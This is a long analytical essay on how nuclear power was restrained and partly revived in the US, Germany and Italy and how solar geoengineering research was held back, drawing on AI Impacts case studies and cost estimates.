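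In October 2026 the energy secretary promised that the Palisades nuclear plant would restart within weeks. Opponents quoted in WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026) called it a "zombie reactor". By 30 November the plant's owner, Holtec, had loaded the fuel but not started the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

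Plans for new reactors have also returned. As recently as autumn 2025, Thomas wrote that nobody was proposing more large ones in the United States. World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Energy Department conditionally offered $17.5 billion in loans for parts that take a long time to make, enough for up to ten AP1000s. *Škoda JS dostala jako první ze střední a východní Evropy certifikaci ASME*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, says work on ten reactors is due to start by 2030 and names operators of AI data centres and large energy companies as the main prospective buyers of the electricity. Data centres need constant power, which reactors can provide without burning fossil fuels.

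In October the Commerce Department outlined a further $120 billion agreement with South Korea for six AP1000s and two South Korean reactors. World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) describes it as a framework, so it is not yet a firm order. If $120 billion covers the whole cost, the reactors would cost roughly $12,800 per kilowatt, less than Vogtle but about fourteen times as much as a gas plant.

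These projects will not clearly show whether safety rules were the main obstacle, because the government is relaxing the rules and lending money at the same time. The first sign that regulation mattered most would be a utility ordering a large reactor under the new rules without federal loans or advance payments from its customers.

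## Nuclear power in Germany and Italy: how it was rejected and whether that has lasted

Germany and Italy are clearer cases than the United States because their governments and voters openly decided to give up nuclear power, both soon after an accident abroad. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Italy had closed all of its reactors by 1990, but in September 2026 its parliament passed a law that prepares for new ones.

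### Germany changes course

The German anti-nuclear movement started in the 1970s, when residents opposed a reactor planned for Wyhl, a village near the French border. Protesters occupied the site in 1975, and the plant was never built. AI Impacts traces several national organisations, including the Green Party, back to that dispute. The movement grew after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, when radioactive fallout reached much of Germany.

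No company began building a reactor in Germany after 1982, partly because stricter rules had raised costs, though by less than in the United States. When politicians later banned new reactors, they were therefore forbidding something that nobody was doing. Closing the existing reactors was a much bigger sacrifice. They produced roughly 25% of the country's electricity before 2011, according to Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. (AI Impacts gives the share in 2010 as 30% in one place and about 20% in another.)

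In 1998 the Greens entered government as the junior partner of the Social Democrats. The coalition banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close the existing ones by about 2022, which became law in 2002. In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government softened the plan by allowing the newest reactors to run into the 2030s.

This extension lasted only a few months. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. About 250,000 Germans joined protests in the following weeks. Merkel suspended the extension almost immediately and took eight older reactors offline, and by May her government had decided to close all 17 by 2022. According to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, the only politicians who voted against the closures wanted them to happen faster. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government kept the last three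 reactors running for a few extra months.

Poor economics cannot explain the decision. Jarvis and colleagues point out that the costs and environmental effects of German reactors had not changed. The reactors were already built and cost only about $10 per MWh to run, less than any coal or gas plant.

### What the closures cost

To estimate the cost of the phase-out, Jarvis and colleagues had to work out what would have happened without it. Comparing the years before and after 2011 would not have been enough, because coal also became cheaper and Germany built a lot of wind and solar power over the same period.

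They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017. The model predicted how much each power plant would produce, given electricity demand, the weather, fuel costs and which other plants were available. They treated each connection to a neighbouring country as a power plant, so the model also predicted imports.

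The researchers then made two predictions for every hour from 2010 to 2017. The first used actual conditions. For the second, they assumed that the closed reactors had kept running at an average of 80% of capacity, and subtracted this output from the demand that other plants had to meet. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

The closures reduced annual nuclear output by 53 TWh. Hard coal plants replaced 28.5 TWh of this, net imports about 10 TWh and gas about 8 TWh. Lignite, a low-grade coal, replaced most of the rest. The table shows the resulting costs in 2017 dollars.

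| Yearly effect of the phase-out | Cost |
|---|---|
| Higher operating costs, including imports | $1.6 billion |
| 36 million more tonnes of carbon dioxide, at $50 a tonne | $1.8 billion |
| About 1,100 more deaths from air pollution, at $7.9 million each | $8.7 billion |
| More illness from air pollution | $0.2 billion |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −$0.2 billion |
| Total | about $12 billion |

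The model predicted the annual output of individual plants well, explaining 93% of the variation in data not used to fit it. The number of deaths is less certain. When the researchers used readings from pollution monitors near power plants instead of reported emissions, the cost of the extra deaths fell to $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. They prefer the higher figure because it covers more pollutants and better accounts for how pollution spreads. The total also depends on the value assigned to a life, and falls to $6.4 billion if each life is valued at $3 million.

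The version Jarvis and colleagues published in 2022 gives a lower range, €3–8 billion a year. AI Impacts still used the working paper's figures in 2023, so its case study probably overstates the cost somewhat. The main conclusion did not change. In *Out of phase* (2022), Deschenes writes that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power when the researchers extended the data to 2019 and allowed for faster investment in renewables.

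Germany would have burned less coal if it had built the same wind and solar plants and also kept its reactors, even though the growth in renewable output from 2011 to 2017 more than covered the lost nuclear output. The phase-out would have done less harm if it caused Germany to build more renewables. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by assuming that it led to an extra 30 TWh a year of renewable electricity by the end of the period, and their estimate of the total cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

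Mark Delucchi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Grist that the study was too narrow. He said everyone already knew that coal probably does more harm than nuclear power, and that the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. His objection reasonably limits how far the study can guide future energy policy, but it does not cast doubt on the estimated cost of closing reactors while coal plants were still running.

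Estimates of the total death toll vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a 2025 preprint, puts it at 5,800. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the campaign group WePlanet, puts it at 19,200. At 1,100 deaths a year, the total for the twelve years from 2011 to 2023 would be about 13,000. WePlanet assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost output, whereas the figures from Jarvis and colleagues imply about 65%.

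### Could the risk of an accident justify the closures?

Jarvis and colleagues also calculated how likely a nuclear accident would have to be for the phase-out to be worthwhile. At $12 billion a year, the closures would cost about $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimate they cite for the cost of the Fukushima disaster is $750 billion. The phase-out would therefore be worthwhile only if, without it, Germany had at least a one-in-three chance of an accident on that scale during those 21 years.

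The actual risk was almost certainly much lower. Even at Devanney's pessimistic rate of one serious accident every 3,000 reactor-years, ten reactors running for 21 years would have about a 7% chance of one.

The result is closer with the lower published cost estimates. At €3 billion a year, the closures would cost €63 billion over the same period, and they would be worthwhile if they prevented an accident that had roughly a 9% chance of happening. The phase-out still fails the test, but only narrowly with the lowest cost estimate and pessimistic assumptions about accidents. A government especially worried about rare disasters could defend it on those assumptions.

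### Who gave up the gain?

The four companies that owned the reactors opposed the phase-out, but they lost much less from it than the country did, so they had less reason to fight it than the total social cost would suggest. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that yearly operating profits from nuclear plants fell by $1.6 billion, about an eighth of that cost. The companies also owned many coal and gas plants, which earned more after the closures. A tax on nuclear fuel would also have taken a large share of the profit from running the reactors for longer.

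Most of the harm fell on people who breathed the polluted air, yet 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate the risk of a nuclear accident because accidents are so visible. By contrast, any particular death is hard to attribute to a coal plant. Merkel therefore faced something like the asymmetric blame that regulators face. Voters would have blamed her for an accident at a German reactor, but few blamed her for deaths from coal.

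### Italy's two referendums, and France

Italy was an early user of nuclear power and had four reactors at the time of the Chernobyl disaster. In November 1987 it held a referendum on three technical questions about nuclear policy. None was directly about closing the plants, but the anti-nuclear side won 70–80% of the vote on each, and the government took this as a rejection of nuclear power. It had closed all four reactors by 1990.

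In Italy, a pro-nuclear government elected in 2008 began planning new reactors. It claimed that abandoning nuclear power had cost the country more than €50 billion. AI Impacts converts this to €1.8 billion a year, but €50 billion spread over the 21 years from 1987 to 2008 is about €2.4 billion a year. Both figures may be unreliable because they are based on a claim by politicians who were arguing for new reactors. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, 94% of voters rejected the government's plan.

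Italians kept using nuclear electricity. Zampano (2026) reports in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* that Italy became one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from reactors in neighbouring countries. These imports made it easier for Italy to do without its own reactors, which moved some of the risk to its neighbours instead of removing it.

France responded differently to similar pressures. It had little oil, and after the 1973 oil crisis the government of Pierre Messmer launched a huge programme to build reactors, known as the Messmer Plan. AI Impacts notes that the government announced the plan without public or parliamentary debate. Reactors came to supply about 70% of French electricity, and protests against them were much less successful than those in Germany.

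Timing probably mattered as well. France already had 43 reactors by 1985, according to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024). Giving up nuclear power after Chernobyl would have meant replacing most of France's electricity supply, whereas Italy had only four reactors to replace. The countries also differed in who could influence the decision. The Italian public had a direct vote, and the German Greens could enter government as part of a coalition.

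### How Chernobyl affected reactor building

Makarin and colleagues looked for the effect of Chernobyl across all 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear power plant. For each country and year, they measured the change in the number of operating reactors. They then compared the average change before and after the accident. In some versions, they adjusted for national income or the country's existing trend.

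After Chernobyl, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year than before. The decline was 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, compared with zero to about 0.3 in the other 19. Democracies had more reactors to begin with, 294 of the world's 363, and had been adding them faster.

These results probably exaggerate the effect of the accident. Reactors take many years to build, so the number in operation depends largely on orders placed long before. American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors after Three Mile Island, and the plants they opened in the 1980s were ones they had ordered before it. The economist Alex Tabarrok, discussing the paper in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), nevertheless writes that Chernobyl ended nuclear construction in the United States.

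The study also has no comparison group of countries that news of Chernobyl did not reach, so anything else that changed around 1986, including that year's collapse in oil prices, could be part of the measured effect. An earlier abstract, Qian's *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (2023), attributes the decline to longer construction delays in democracies. Such delays would explain how an accident could quickly reduce the number of reactors opening, even though companies had ordered them years before.

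There is better evidence from Sweden that Chernobyl changed how people voted. Fallout landed unevenly across the country, and in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, Mehic (2023) compared contamination in each municipality with election results. After adjusting for earlier opinions about nuclear power, he found that people in areas with more fallout were more likely to vote for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988.

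But being near a nuclear disaster does not always turn a country against nuclear power. The Kennan Institute, a research centre in Washington, observes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by the memory of the accident. Ukraine, where it happened, later got more than half of its electricity from reactors.

### Who made use of the accident

Makarin and colleagues think that fossil fuel interests used fear of another Chernobyl to oppose nuclear power, a competitor. They compared how the same politicians in the US Congress voted on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014 after receiving more or less money from fossil fuel companies. Before the accident, politicians were not more likely to vote against nuclear power when they had received more of this money. Afterwards they were, particularly on close votes and on bills that directly affected nuclear investment.

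American newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles after Chernobyl than other papers did. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. They did not speak more about other safety or health issues, which suggests they were not simply more concerned about public safety.

This doesn't prove that money changed anyone's vote, since companies may have given more to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. But it supports Korzekwa's suspicion that some people find a warning shot useful for arguments they would have made anyway. It also complicates AI Impacts' account of nuclear power as a resisted temptation, because while many opponents feared accidents that could hurt other people, some of their most powerful allies were protecting their own businesses or jobs.

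The response to Chernobyl also had effects that its supporters presumably did not intend. With fewer new reactors available, democracies kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues found that these plants were more likely to have accidents. They also estimate that air pollution caused by the missing nuclear capacity led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. They warn against taking this number literally, and they do not judge whether the slowdown did more harm than good, because they could not measure the benefit of avoiding meltdowns.

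AI Impacts says that Fukushima was somewhat like a warning shot because its consequences "were not that terrible". That is true of the radiation, from which the Japanese government has confirmed one death, but not of the economic damage, which the Japan Center for Economic Research put at $330–750 billion over forty years. A warning shot can therefore be a catastrophe itself, and governments that react strongly to one are not necessarily overreacting.

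Even then, the reaction may not last. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima but has since restarted some of them.

### New laws, but few new reactors

On 23 September 2026 the Italian Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law on nuclear power that the lower house had passed in June. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's government argued that Italy needed reactors to meet growing demand, reduce emissions and depend less on imported energy. According to Reuters' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni's plan to restart nuclear power*, ministers also said that improvements in technology and safety had made the 1987 vote obsolete.

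The law gives the government twelve months to write rules on licensing, safety and waste, but it does not authorise any reactors or choose any sites. Pagella Politica explained in *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) that the president still had to sign it after the Senate vote. The energy minister promised to finish the rules by the end of 2026, and the government hopes to open the first plants around 2033 or 2034, according to San Marino RTV's *Nucleare, via libera definitivo del Senato*. It wants small modular reactors, which companies would make largely in factories.

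Local opposition could still stop the plan. In a June poll, 51% of Italians supported a return to nuclear power, but a majority opposed a plant near their home. Italy also has no permanent store for the waste from its old reactors, according to *Giorgia Meloni a scris istorie* (Știrile ProTV). Even if the government meets its target, Italy will have gone more than forty years without producing nuclear power.

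In March 2023 AI Impacts listed Belgium, Switzerland and Taiwan as phasing out nuclear power and Denmark as banning it. Politicians in all four have since reconsidered:

- **Belgium:** Parliament repealed the 2003 phase-out law in May 2025. Three reactors nevertheless closed that year, leaving two with permission to run until 2035.
- **Switzerland:** Voters approved a ban on new plants in 2017, but existing reactors may run for as long as they are safe. In August 2025 the government proposed lifting the ban.
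- **Taiwan:** The last reactor closed in May 2025. In a referendum that August, about three-quarters of voters supported restarting it if it was safe, but too few people voted yes for the result to count.
- **Denmark:** Parliament excluded nuclear power from its energy plans in 1985, and the country has never had a nuclear power station. In May 2025 the government said it would study small reactors.

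Poland has also changed its mind and is now investing in nuclear power again. It abandoned a plant at Żarnowiec, on the Baltic coast, after protests and a regional referendum in 1990 (*The Political Afterlife of a Nuclear Catastrophe*, London Ukrainian Review).

Germany's decision to give up nuclear power will be the hardest to reverse quickly. No German nuclear power plant has run since April 2023, and the owners have been dismantling them. A new government could repeal the ban with one vote, but companies would then have to restore old plants or build new ones, at great expense and with few experienced workers.

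The promise to close reactors in the future was the least durable restraint, since Merkel's government weakened Germany's plan within a decade. Bans on new plants have lasted longer, but politicians are now reconsidering or repealing several of them because they want secure, low-carbon electricity. Closing and dismantling reactors has had the most lasting effect, because it still limits what a country can do after voters and politicians change their minds.

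## Solar geoengineering: who could do it and what has held it back

No country has ever used solar geoengineering. Germany gave up reactors it was already using, but restraint on solar geoengineering began at the research stage. For decades hardly any scientists published on the subject, and when researchers later planned outdoor experiments, the two best-known projects ended without releasing anything.

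### How reflective particles would cool the Earth

Stratospheric aerosol injection imitates the cooling effect of large volcanic eruptions. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, released enough sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere to cool the world by about 0.5°C for more than a year. The gas turns into tiny droplets that reflect sunlight back into space. High-altitude aircraft could release the same gas, or reflective particles, about 18 kilometres up.

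Burning fossil fuels already puts millions of tonnes of sulphur particles into the lower atmosphere, where they offset around 0.5°C of warming but fall as acid rain within days or weeks. In the stratosphere they typically last 12 to 18 months (Roberts, 2026, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*), so a much smaller quantity can provide the same cooling, as long as somebody keeps replacing it.

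To cancel the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, the particles would need to reduce the sunlight the Earth absorbs by only about 1.7%. The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and doubling the carbon dioxide traps roughly 4 watts more heat per square metre (4 ÷ 240 ≈ 1.7%).

Climate models consistently show that this would lower the average temperature. Cooling could start within months, according to Lazard (2026) in *Planetary Power*, a collection of articles for the think tank Carnegie Europe. In *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, the philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin and the climate scientist Daniele Visioni cite a review which found that nearly all regions would have a climate closer to the historical one than if warming continued. But the models' projections for ozone and regional rainfall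 differ widely, and in some places they differ even on whether the climate would become wetter or drier.

Solar geoengineering would leave carbon dioxide building up in the atmosphere, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic. Sulphur dioxide also contributes to acid rain and damages the ozone layer.

The most frightening risk is "termination shock", the rapid warming that would follow if a war or financial collapse stopped the flights. The particles would fall out within a year or two, but the greenhouse gases would remain. If the particles had been offsetting 1°C of warming and all of it returned within five years, the world would warm eight to ten times as fast as it does now. An operator could avoid this by reducing the dose gradually, and after an accidental interruption it would have some months to resume, but neither remedy would help if nobody could restart the flights.

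### What it would cost and who would gain

In his case study for AI Impacts, Heninger considers four kinds of actor. Each would face the same direct cost of $1–10 billion a year. Dimmer sunlight would also reduce solar panel output and possibly crop growth, which he thinks would cost the world $100 billion a year or less.

| Actor | Likely gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Group of countries or world body | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Members would have to agree on a controversial policy |
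| Large country | About $10 billion a year after costs | Too little research on the risks |
| Coastal city | Less flooding, in some cities worth more than the direct cost | Sea defences cost the same or less |
| Oil company | Marginal | Public anger and the loss of important markets |

Heninger considers large countries the most likely to go ahead, because they have the money and need nobody's agreement. However, his estimate of their gain is surprisingly low. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if it received the same share of the global benefit, it would gain at least $250 billion a year by mid-century.

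The gap comes from his method. He looked at what large countries already spend on climate policy, and at the net gains they expect from it, which are both in the tens of billions of dollars. The $10 billion therefore reflects how much governments act on the threat today more than what cooling would be worth to them. (The summary of his study gives a higher figure, "at least tens of billions".)

Heninger also looked at oil companies' spending. The largest companies earn $10–25 billion a year. Some have spent tens of millions a year on denying climate change, an amount too small to pay for any useful cooling. Some have put a few billion a year into green investments, and that much might be enough.

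Recent cost estimates are higher than Heninger's. SciTechDaily describes a plan to cool the polar regions by 2°C with about 125 specially designed tanker aircraft, at $11 billion a year. That is less than a third of the cost of cooling the whole planet by 2°C, so global cooling would cost more than $33 billion a year.

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, gives a similar figure. Its chief executive told Paddison (*This company says it can help cool the planet for $10 billion*) that a million tonnes of its particles would cool the Earth by 0.5°C and cost about $10 billion, and that a fresh supply would be needed every year. At that rate, 2°C of cooling would cost $40 billion. Stardust is trying to sell the particles and has not tested them outdoors, so its price is only a rough guide.

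On these figures, the top of Heninger's range would pay for about half a degree of cooling. That hardly changes the decision for a large country, since even $40 billion is only about 2% of world defence spending. But $40 billion is more than the entire profit of the largest oil companies.

The Maldives could not afford the aircraft for solar geoengineering, because $10 billion is more than its economy produces in a year. Vice's *With a few billion dollars you could change the world's weather patterns* nevertheless quotes a writer who asks who could stop the country from sending them up. The researcher Wake Smith told Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) that even cooling only the poles would require doubling the size of airports in Stockholm, St Petersburg and Anchorage and building a new one in both Chile and Argentina. He put this construction at about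 $15 billion and concluded that only the largest economies could afford the scheme.

The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control. Reynolds and Wagner's *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* considers a campaign in which private groups send up many small balloons. This would need no airports, but it would have to lift the same mass of material.

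### Why one country might act at everyone's expense

Cutting emissions is expensive and benefits everybody, so each country is tempted to be a free rider and leave the cuts to others. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that geoengineering has the opposite problem. It is so cheap that the country that wants the most cooling can impose its choice on the rest. He called such a country a "free driver".

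Suppose country A wants 0.5°C of cooling, B wants 1°C and C wants 2°C. Each loses $100 billion a year multiplied by the square of the difference, in degrees, between the actual cooling and the amount it wants. Their combined loss is smallest, at about $117 billion a year, when the cooling equals the average of the three amounts, about 1.17°C.

C still has a reason to cool further. At 1.17°C of cooling, it loses $69 billion a year, and it could eliminate that loss by adding the remaining 0.83°C for about $17 billion at Stardust's price. A's loss would then rise from $44 billion to $225 billion, and B's from $3 billion to $100 billion. A and B could not prevent this by spraying less, because C can provide all the cooling it wants on its own.

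Without geoengineering, the three countries would lose $525 billion in total, so in this example even a free driver leaves the world better off overall. But A would have lost only $25 billion, and C does not bear the extra loss its decision imposes on A.

A and B might respond by warming the planet again, which is known as "counter-geoengineering". Nobody gains from an expensive contest between heating and cooling, so researchers writing for LSE used a two-player game to test whether the threat of one would make countries more willing to sign a treaty. The threat could deter C only if C believed that A and B would carry it out.

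No free driver has appeared so far, and the risk of retaliation is one likely reason. Weitzman's reasoning depends on low cost, but the flights might not be the only expense. A fleet of aircraft would be easy to detect, and angry neighbours could impose sanctions or worse. In *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026), Erin Sikorsky, a former American intelligence official, says that the United States and China could each stop somebody else's programme if they wanted to. That protects the world against a small free driver, but not against the United States or China.

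### The taboo on publishing

Governments knew of the idea long before scientists studied it seriously. In 1965 a committee advising President Lyndon Johnson suggested spreading reflective particles over the oceans. By Heninger's count, researchers published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering until 2006.

In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*. ("Albedo" is the share of sunlight that a surface or planet reflects.) Sulphur pollution from fossil fuels harms people's health but also masks some warming, so cleaning the air would make the world hotter. To address this dilemma, Crutzen suggested that a smaller amount of sulphur in the stratosphere might preserve the cooling effect.

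A senior figure at the US National Academy of Sciences, quoted in the magazine VQR, said many scientists opposed publishing the essay "even after peer review and revisions" for reasons that were "not wholly scientific". In *Geo-engineering in vogue…* (2006), a post on the blog RealClimate, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt noted that the journal was taking the unusual step of printing commentaries alongside the essay. He predicted that the idea was unlikely to gain much traction.

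He was wrong, at least about research. By 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Lawrence and Crutzen (2017), in *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering*, claim only that the 2006 essay and its commentaries "contributed" to the change. Worsening forecasts of climate change may also have drawn people to the subject. But the essay probably mattered a great deal, because the number of papers rose so soon after it was published.

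Crutzen's article appeared in *Climatic Change*, whose editor was its founder, the climatologist Stephen Schneider. AI Impacts misnames the journal *Climate Change* and calls Crutzen "an editor" of it, and Korzekwa repeats that an editor broke the taboo. The mistake about Crutzen's role probably comes from the label on his article, "An Editorial Essay". SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight, also calls the article an editorial essay but describes Crutzen only as a Nobel laureate.

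The difference affects what the episode can teach. An editor could have used his position to print his own views, whereas Crutzen needed somebody else to publish them over the objections of colleagues. His scientific reputation presumably helped. Prestige did not make the subject respectable at once, however. David Keith, the best-known researcher in the field, has received death threats over his work, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Should we fiddle with Earth's thermostat?*

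### SPICE and SCoPEx

Once scientists could publish on geoengineering, the dispute moved to outdoor experiments. Two projects became the main examples.

British researchers planned the first, SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). They wanted to raise a tethered balloon with a one-kilometre hose and spray a small amount of water, to test whether a larger version could deliver particles to the stratosphere. In September 2011 the public body funding the project postponed the launch because the researchers had not discussed it enough with the public. More than 50 campaign groups then signed a letter demanding an end to the project. The philosopher Adrian Currie describes the episode in *Geoengineering Tensions*.

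The SPICE researchers cancelled the launch themselves in May 2012, saying that there were too few rules for such research and that one of the investigators had applied for a patent on the technology. Heninger attributes the failure of outdoor experiments mainly to scientists' opposition and campaigning. Both may have influenced the team, but the conflict of interest over the patent was a separate problem.

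Harvard's SCoPEx (Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment) fits his explanation better. The researchers eventually hoped to release a little calcium carbonate dust and measure how it behaved. They first planned to test their equipment over Arctic Sweden, without releasing any dust, but abandoned the flight in 2021 after intense local opposition, including from the indigenous Saami people. According to Marcus, in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, the Saami argued that the plan violated their philosophy towards the Earth and would do nothing about the causes of climate change. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

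The Bulgarian article *Блокиране на слънцето* (bGlobal) reports that two small outdoor experiments have released particles since 2008, one in Russia and one in the United Kingdom. AI Impacts' statement that two attempts since 2010 both failed describes the prominent university projects but is too simple as a history of the field.

### Did opposition prevent deployment?

Heninger describes three barriers. The taboo first kept scientists from publishing, opposition then kept them from experimenting, and without experiments no large country is willing to deploy the technology. He concludes that "preventing research can prevent implementation".

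The evidence is good for the middle step. Local opponents and campaigners helped to stop experiments, and Heninger argues that sceptical climate scientists discourage public funding through the reports and advice they give to governments. Currie adds that famous failures such as SPICE deter other researchers, because a young scientist who joins a controversial project risks having nothing to publish.

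The last step is much weaker, because the cancelled experiments could not have answered the questions a government would ask. SPICE would have sprayed water. SCoPEx might have improved models of how particles behave, which would have been useful because, according to Roberts, researchers disagree by a factor of two on basic aerosol physics. But neither experiment could have shown how years of global cooling would affect the monsoon. O'Loughlin and Visioni, who favour some small experiments, accept that such trials cannot resolve most large-scale uncertainties. Some scientists think only full deployment would be a real test.

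Governments also have reason to wait because most of the benefit Heninger estimates lies decades in the future, and cooling would start within months of deployment. A government that expects to need cooling in 2050 therefore gains little by starting now. It does have a reason to fund research in advance, so the lack of immediate need explains the absence of deployment much better than it explains the shortage of research money.

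Fear of blame has also held back solar geoengineering. If 20 large farming regions each had a 10% chance of a severe drought in any year, and the droughts were independent, the chance of at least one in the first year of spraying would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The drought might have happened anyway, but the country doing the spraying could not prove it. Voters and foreign governments would probably hold that country responsible, while few people would thank it for a heatwave that didn't happen.

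No court or treaty sets out how to judge such a claim or who would pay, which makes the problem worse. Heninger doubts that legal uncertainty alone would stop a large country, since large countries often pursue their own interests when the law is unclear. He is probably right about a country that expects a big immediate gain, but the uncertainty may be enough to deter one that expects a small gain and could face a large bill.

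Solar geoengineering therefore fits AI Impacts' definition better as a case of resisted research than of resisted deployment. People stopped experiments largely because they feared harm to others. Governments that have not sprayed may share that concern, but they have also had little to gain so far by acting early.

### The argument over research

Since 2022 hundreds of researchers have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a proposed commitment for governments. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) summarises it as a call to end public funding for research in the field. The agreement would also commit governments to banning outdoor experiments, refusing patents, never deploying the technology and opposing it in international institutions.

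Its supporters think no existing institution could control the planet's temperature fairly. They expect rich countries to choose the temperature and poor ones to live with the results. They also fear a moral hazard, in which governments and oil companies feel less pressure to cut emissions now because people believe that aircraft can cool the planet later. The Salvadoran engineer and campaigner Ricardo Navarro, whom Currie quotes, calls geoengineering a "perfect" excuse for those who have neglected climate change. On this view, even harmless research is dangerous because it makes the excuse more believable.

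Some of the people most exposed to warming share these doubts. Project Syndicate's *Let's Talk About Geoengineering*, written from Fiji, argues that Pacific islanders think the idea "barely merits discussion". A country threatened by warming may therefore not be willing to act as a free driver.

Supporters of research reply that ignorance is also dangerous. The Oxford Geoengineering Programme warned that a desperate government might one day use a method nobody had studied properly, or reject one that would have worked safely. Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, also warns that governments could face the decision in ten years without safe options. He has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the Oxford researchers had no product to sell and reached a similar conclusion.

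O'Loughlin and Visioni propose judging each field experiment by its scientific rigour, safety, usefulness and openness. They assume that research should continue, so their criteria cannot persuade someone who wants it to stop. The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann object that even a small trial helps to develop a technology that "Musk, Trump or Putin" might use on a large scale. O'Loughlin and Visioni answer that this objection ignores how trials can correct specific errors in climate models. A trial could correct such errors and also help to develop the technology.

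The disagreement depends largely on how politicians would respond to a successful trial. If they postponed emissions cuts because of it, the harm could outweigh the value of what was learned. But if they are going to cut emissions too slowly anyway, refusing to do research leaves people without a remedy for the warming. Heninger leans towards the second possibility because current climate policy is already far from what he would expect of a rational actor. Nobody has strong evidence about how much a successful trial would delay emissions cuts.

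Opinion has moved in both directions. The Environmental Defense Fund now runs a large research programme, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, another big American environmental group, supports research. But Ted Nordhaus, who had argued for research for years, writes in Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* that he became more worried as the subject moved "from the fanciful to the practical".

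### Start-ups, public money and bans

Heninger's list of actors includes no company that sells cooling. Two start-ups have since tried to sell it without waiting for scientists to agree.

Make Sunsets, an American company, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022. It sells "Cooling Credits" online to fund its flights, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Its co-founder Luke Iseman told Noema that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it" (*Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*). The flights in Mexico hurt nobody and released far too little sulphur dioxide to affect the climate, but Mexico responded by banning solar geoengineering experiments.

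Stardust is a much more serious attempt. Two former Israeli government physicists and a colleague founded it in 2023, and it has raised $75 million. In May 2026 it revealed that its particles are amorphous silica, a common food additive. One version has a calcium carbonate core. The company claims the particles would be safer than sulphur. Keith says it is "greatly overclaiming", partly because particles could pick up harmful substances on their way down. Stardust's six papers had not yet been peer reviewed.

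An early Stardust presentation for investors, from 2023, forecast full global deployment as soon as 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. Stardust says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking. On that forecast, a supplier might capture at most 0.15% of the total benefit, which Heninger puts at $1–10 trillion, but this was still enough to attract investors.

Stardust has so far acted more cautiously than its plans suggested. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that outdoor experiments could begin in April. Paddison later reported that the company had tested its particles only in the laboratory and hoped to test them outdoors within a few years, under government supervision. It had earlier checked measuring equipment outdoors using the white smoke used at air shows. The company does not regard this as a geoengineering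 experiment, but SRM360's *Stardust* lists it as one.

In April 2026 Stardust also published its own safety principles (Hiar, 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*). Shuchi Talati, who runs a non-profit that wants poorer countries to have a say in decisions about solar geoengineering, objected that a company cannot write its own standards and then certify that it meets them.

Governments have also begun to fund research. In 2025 the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed about £57 million to research on cooling the Earth, the programme that Pierrehumbert and Mann criticised. It includes several small outdoor experiments in the same country where SPICE, a proposed test with a hose and water, had failed.

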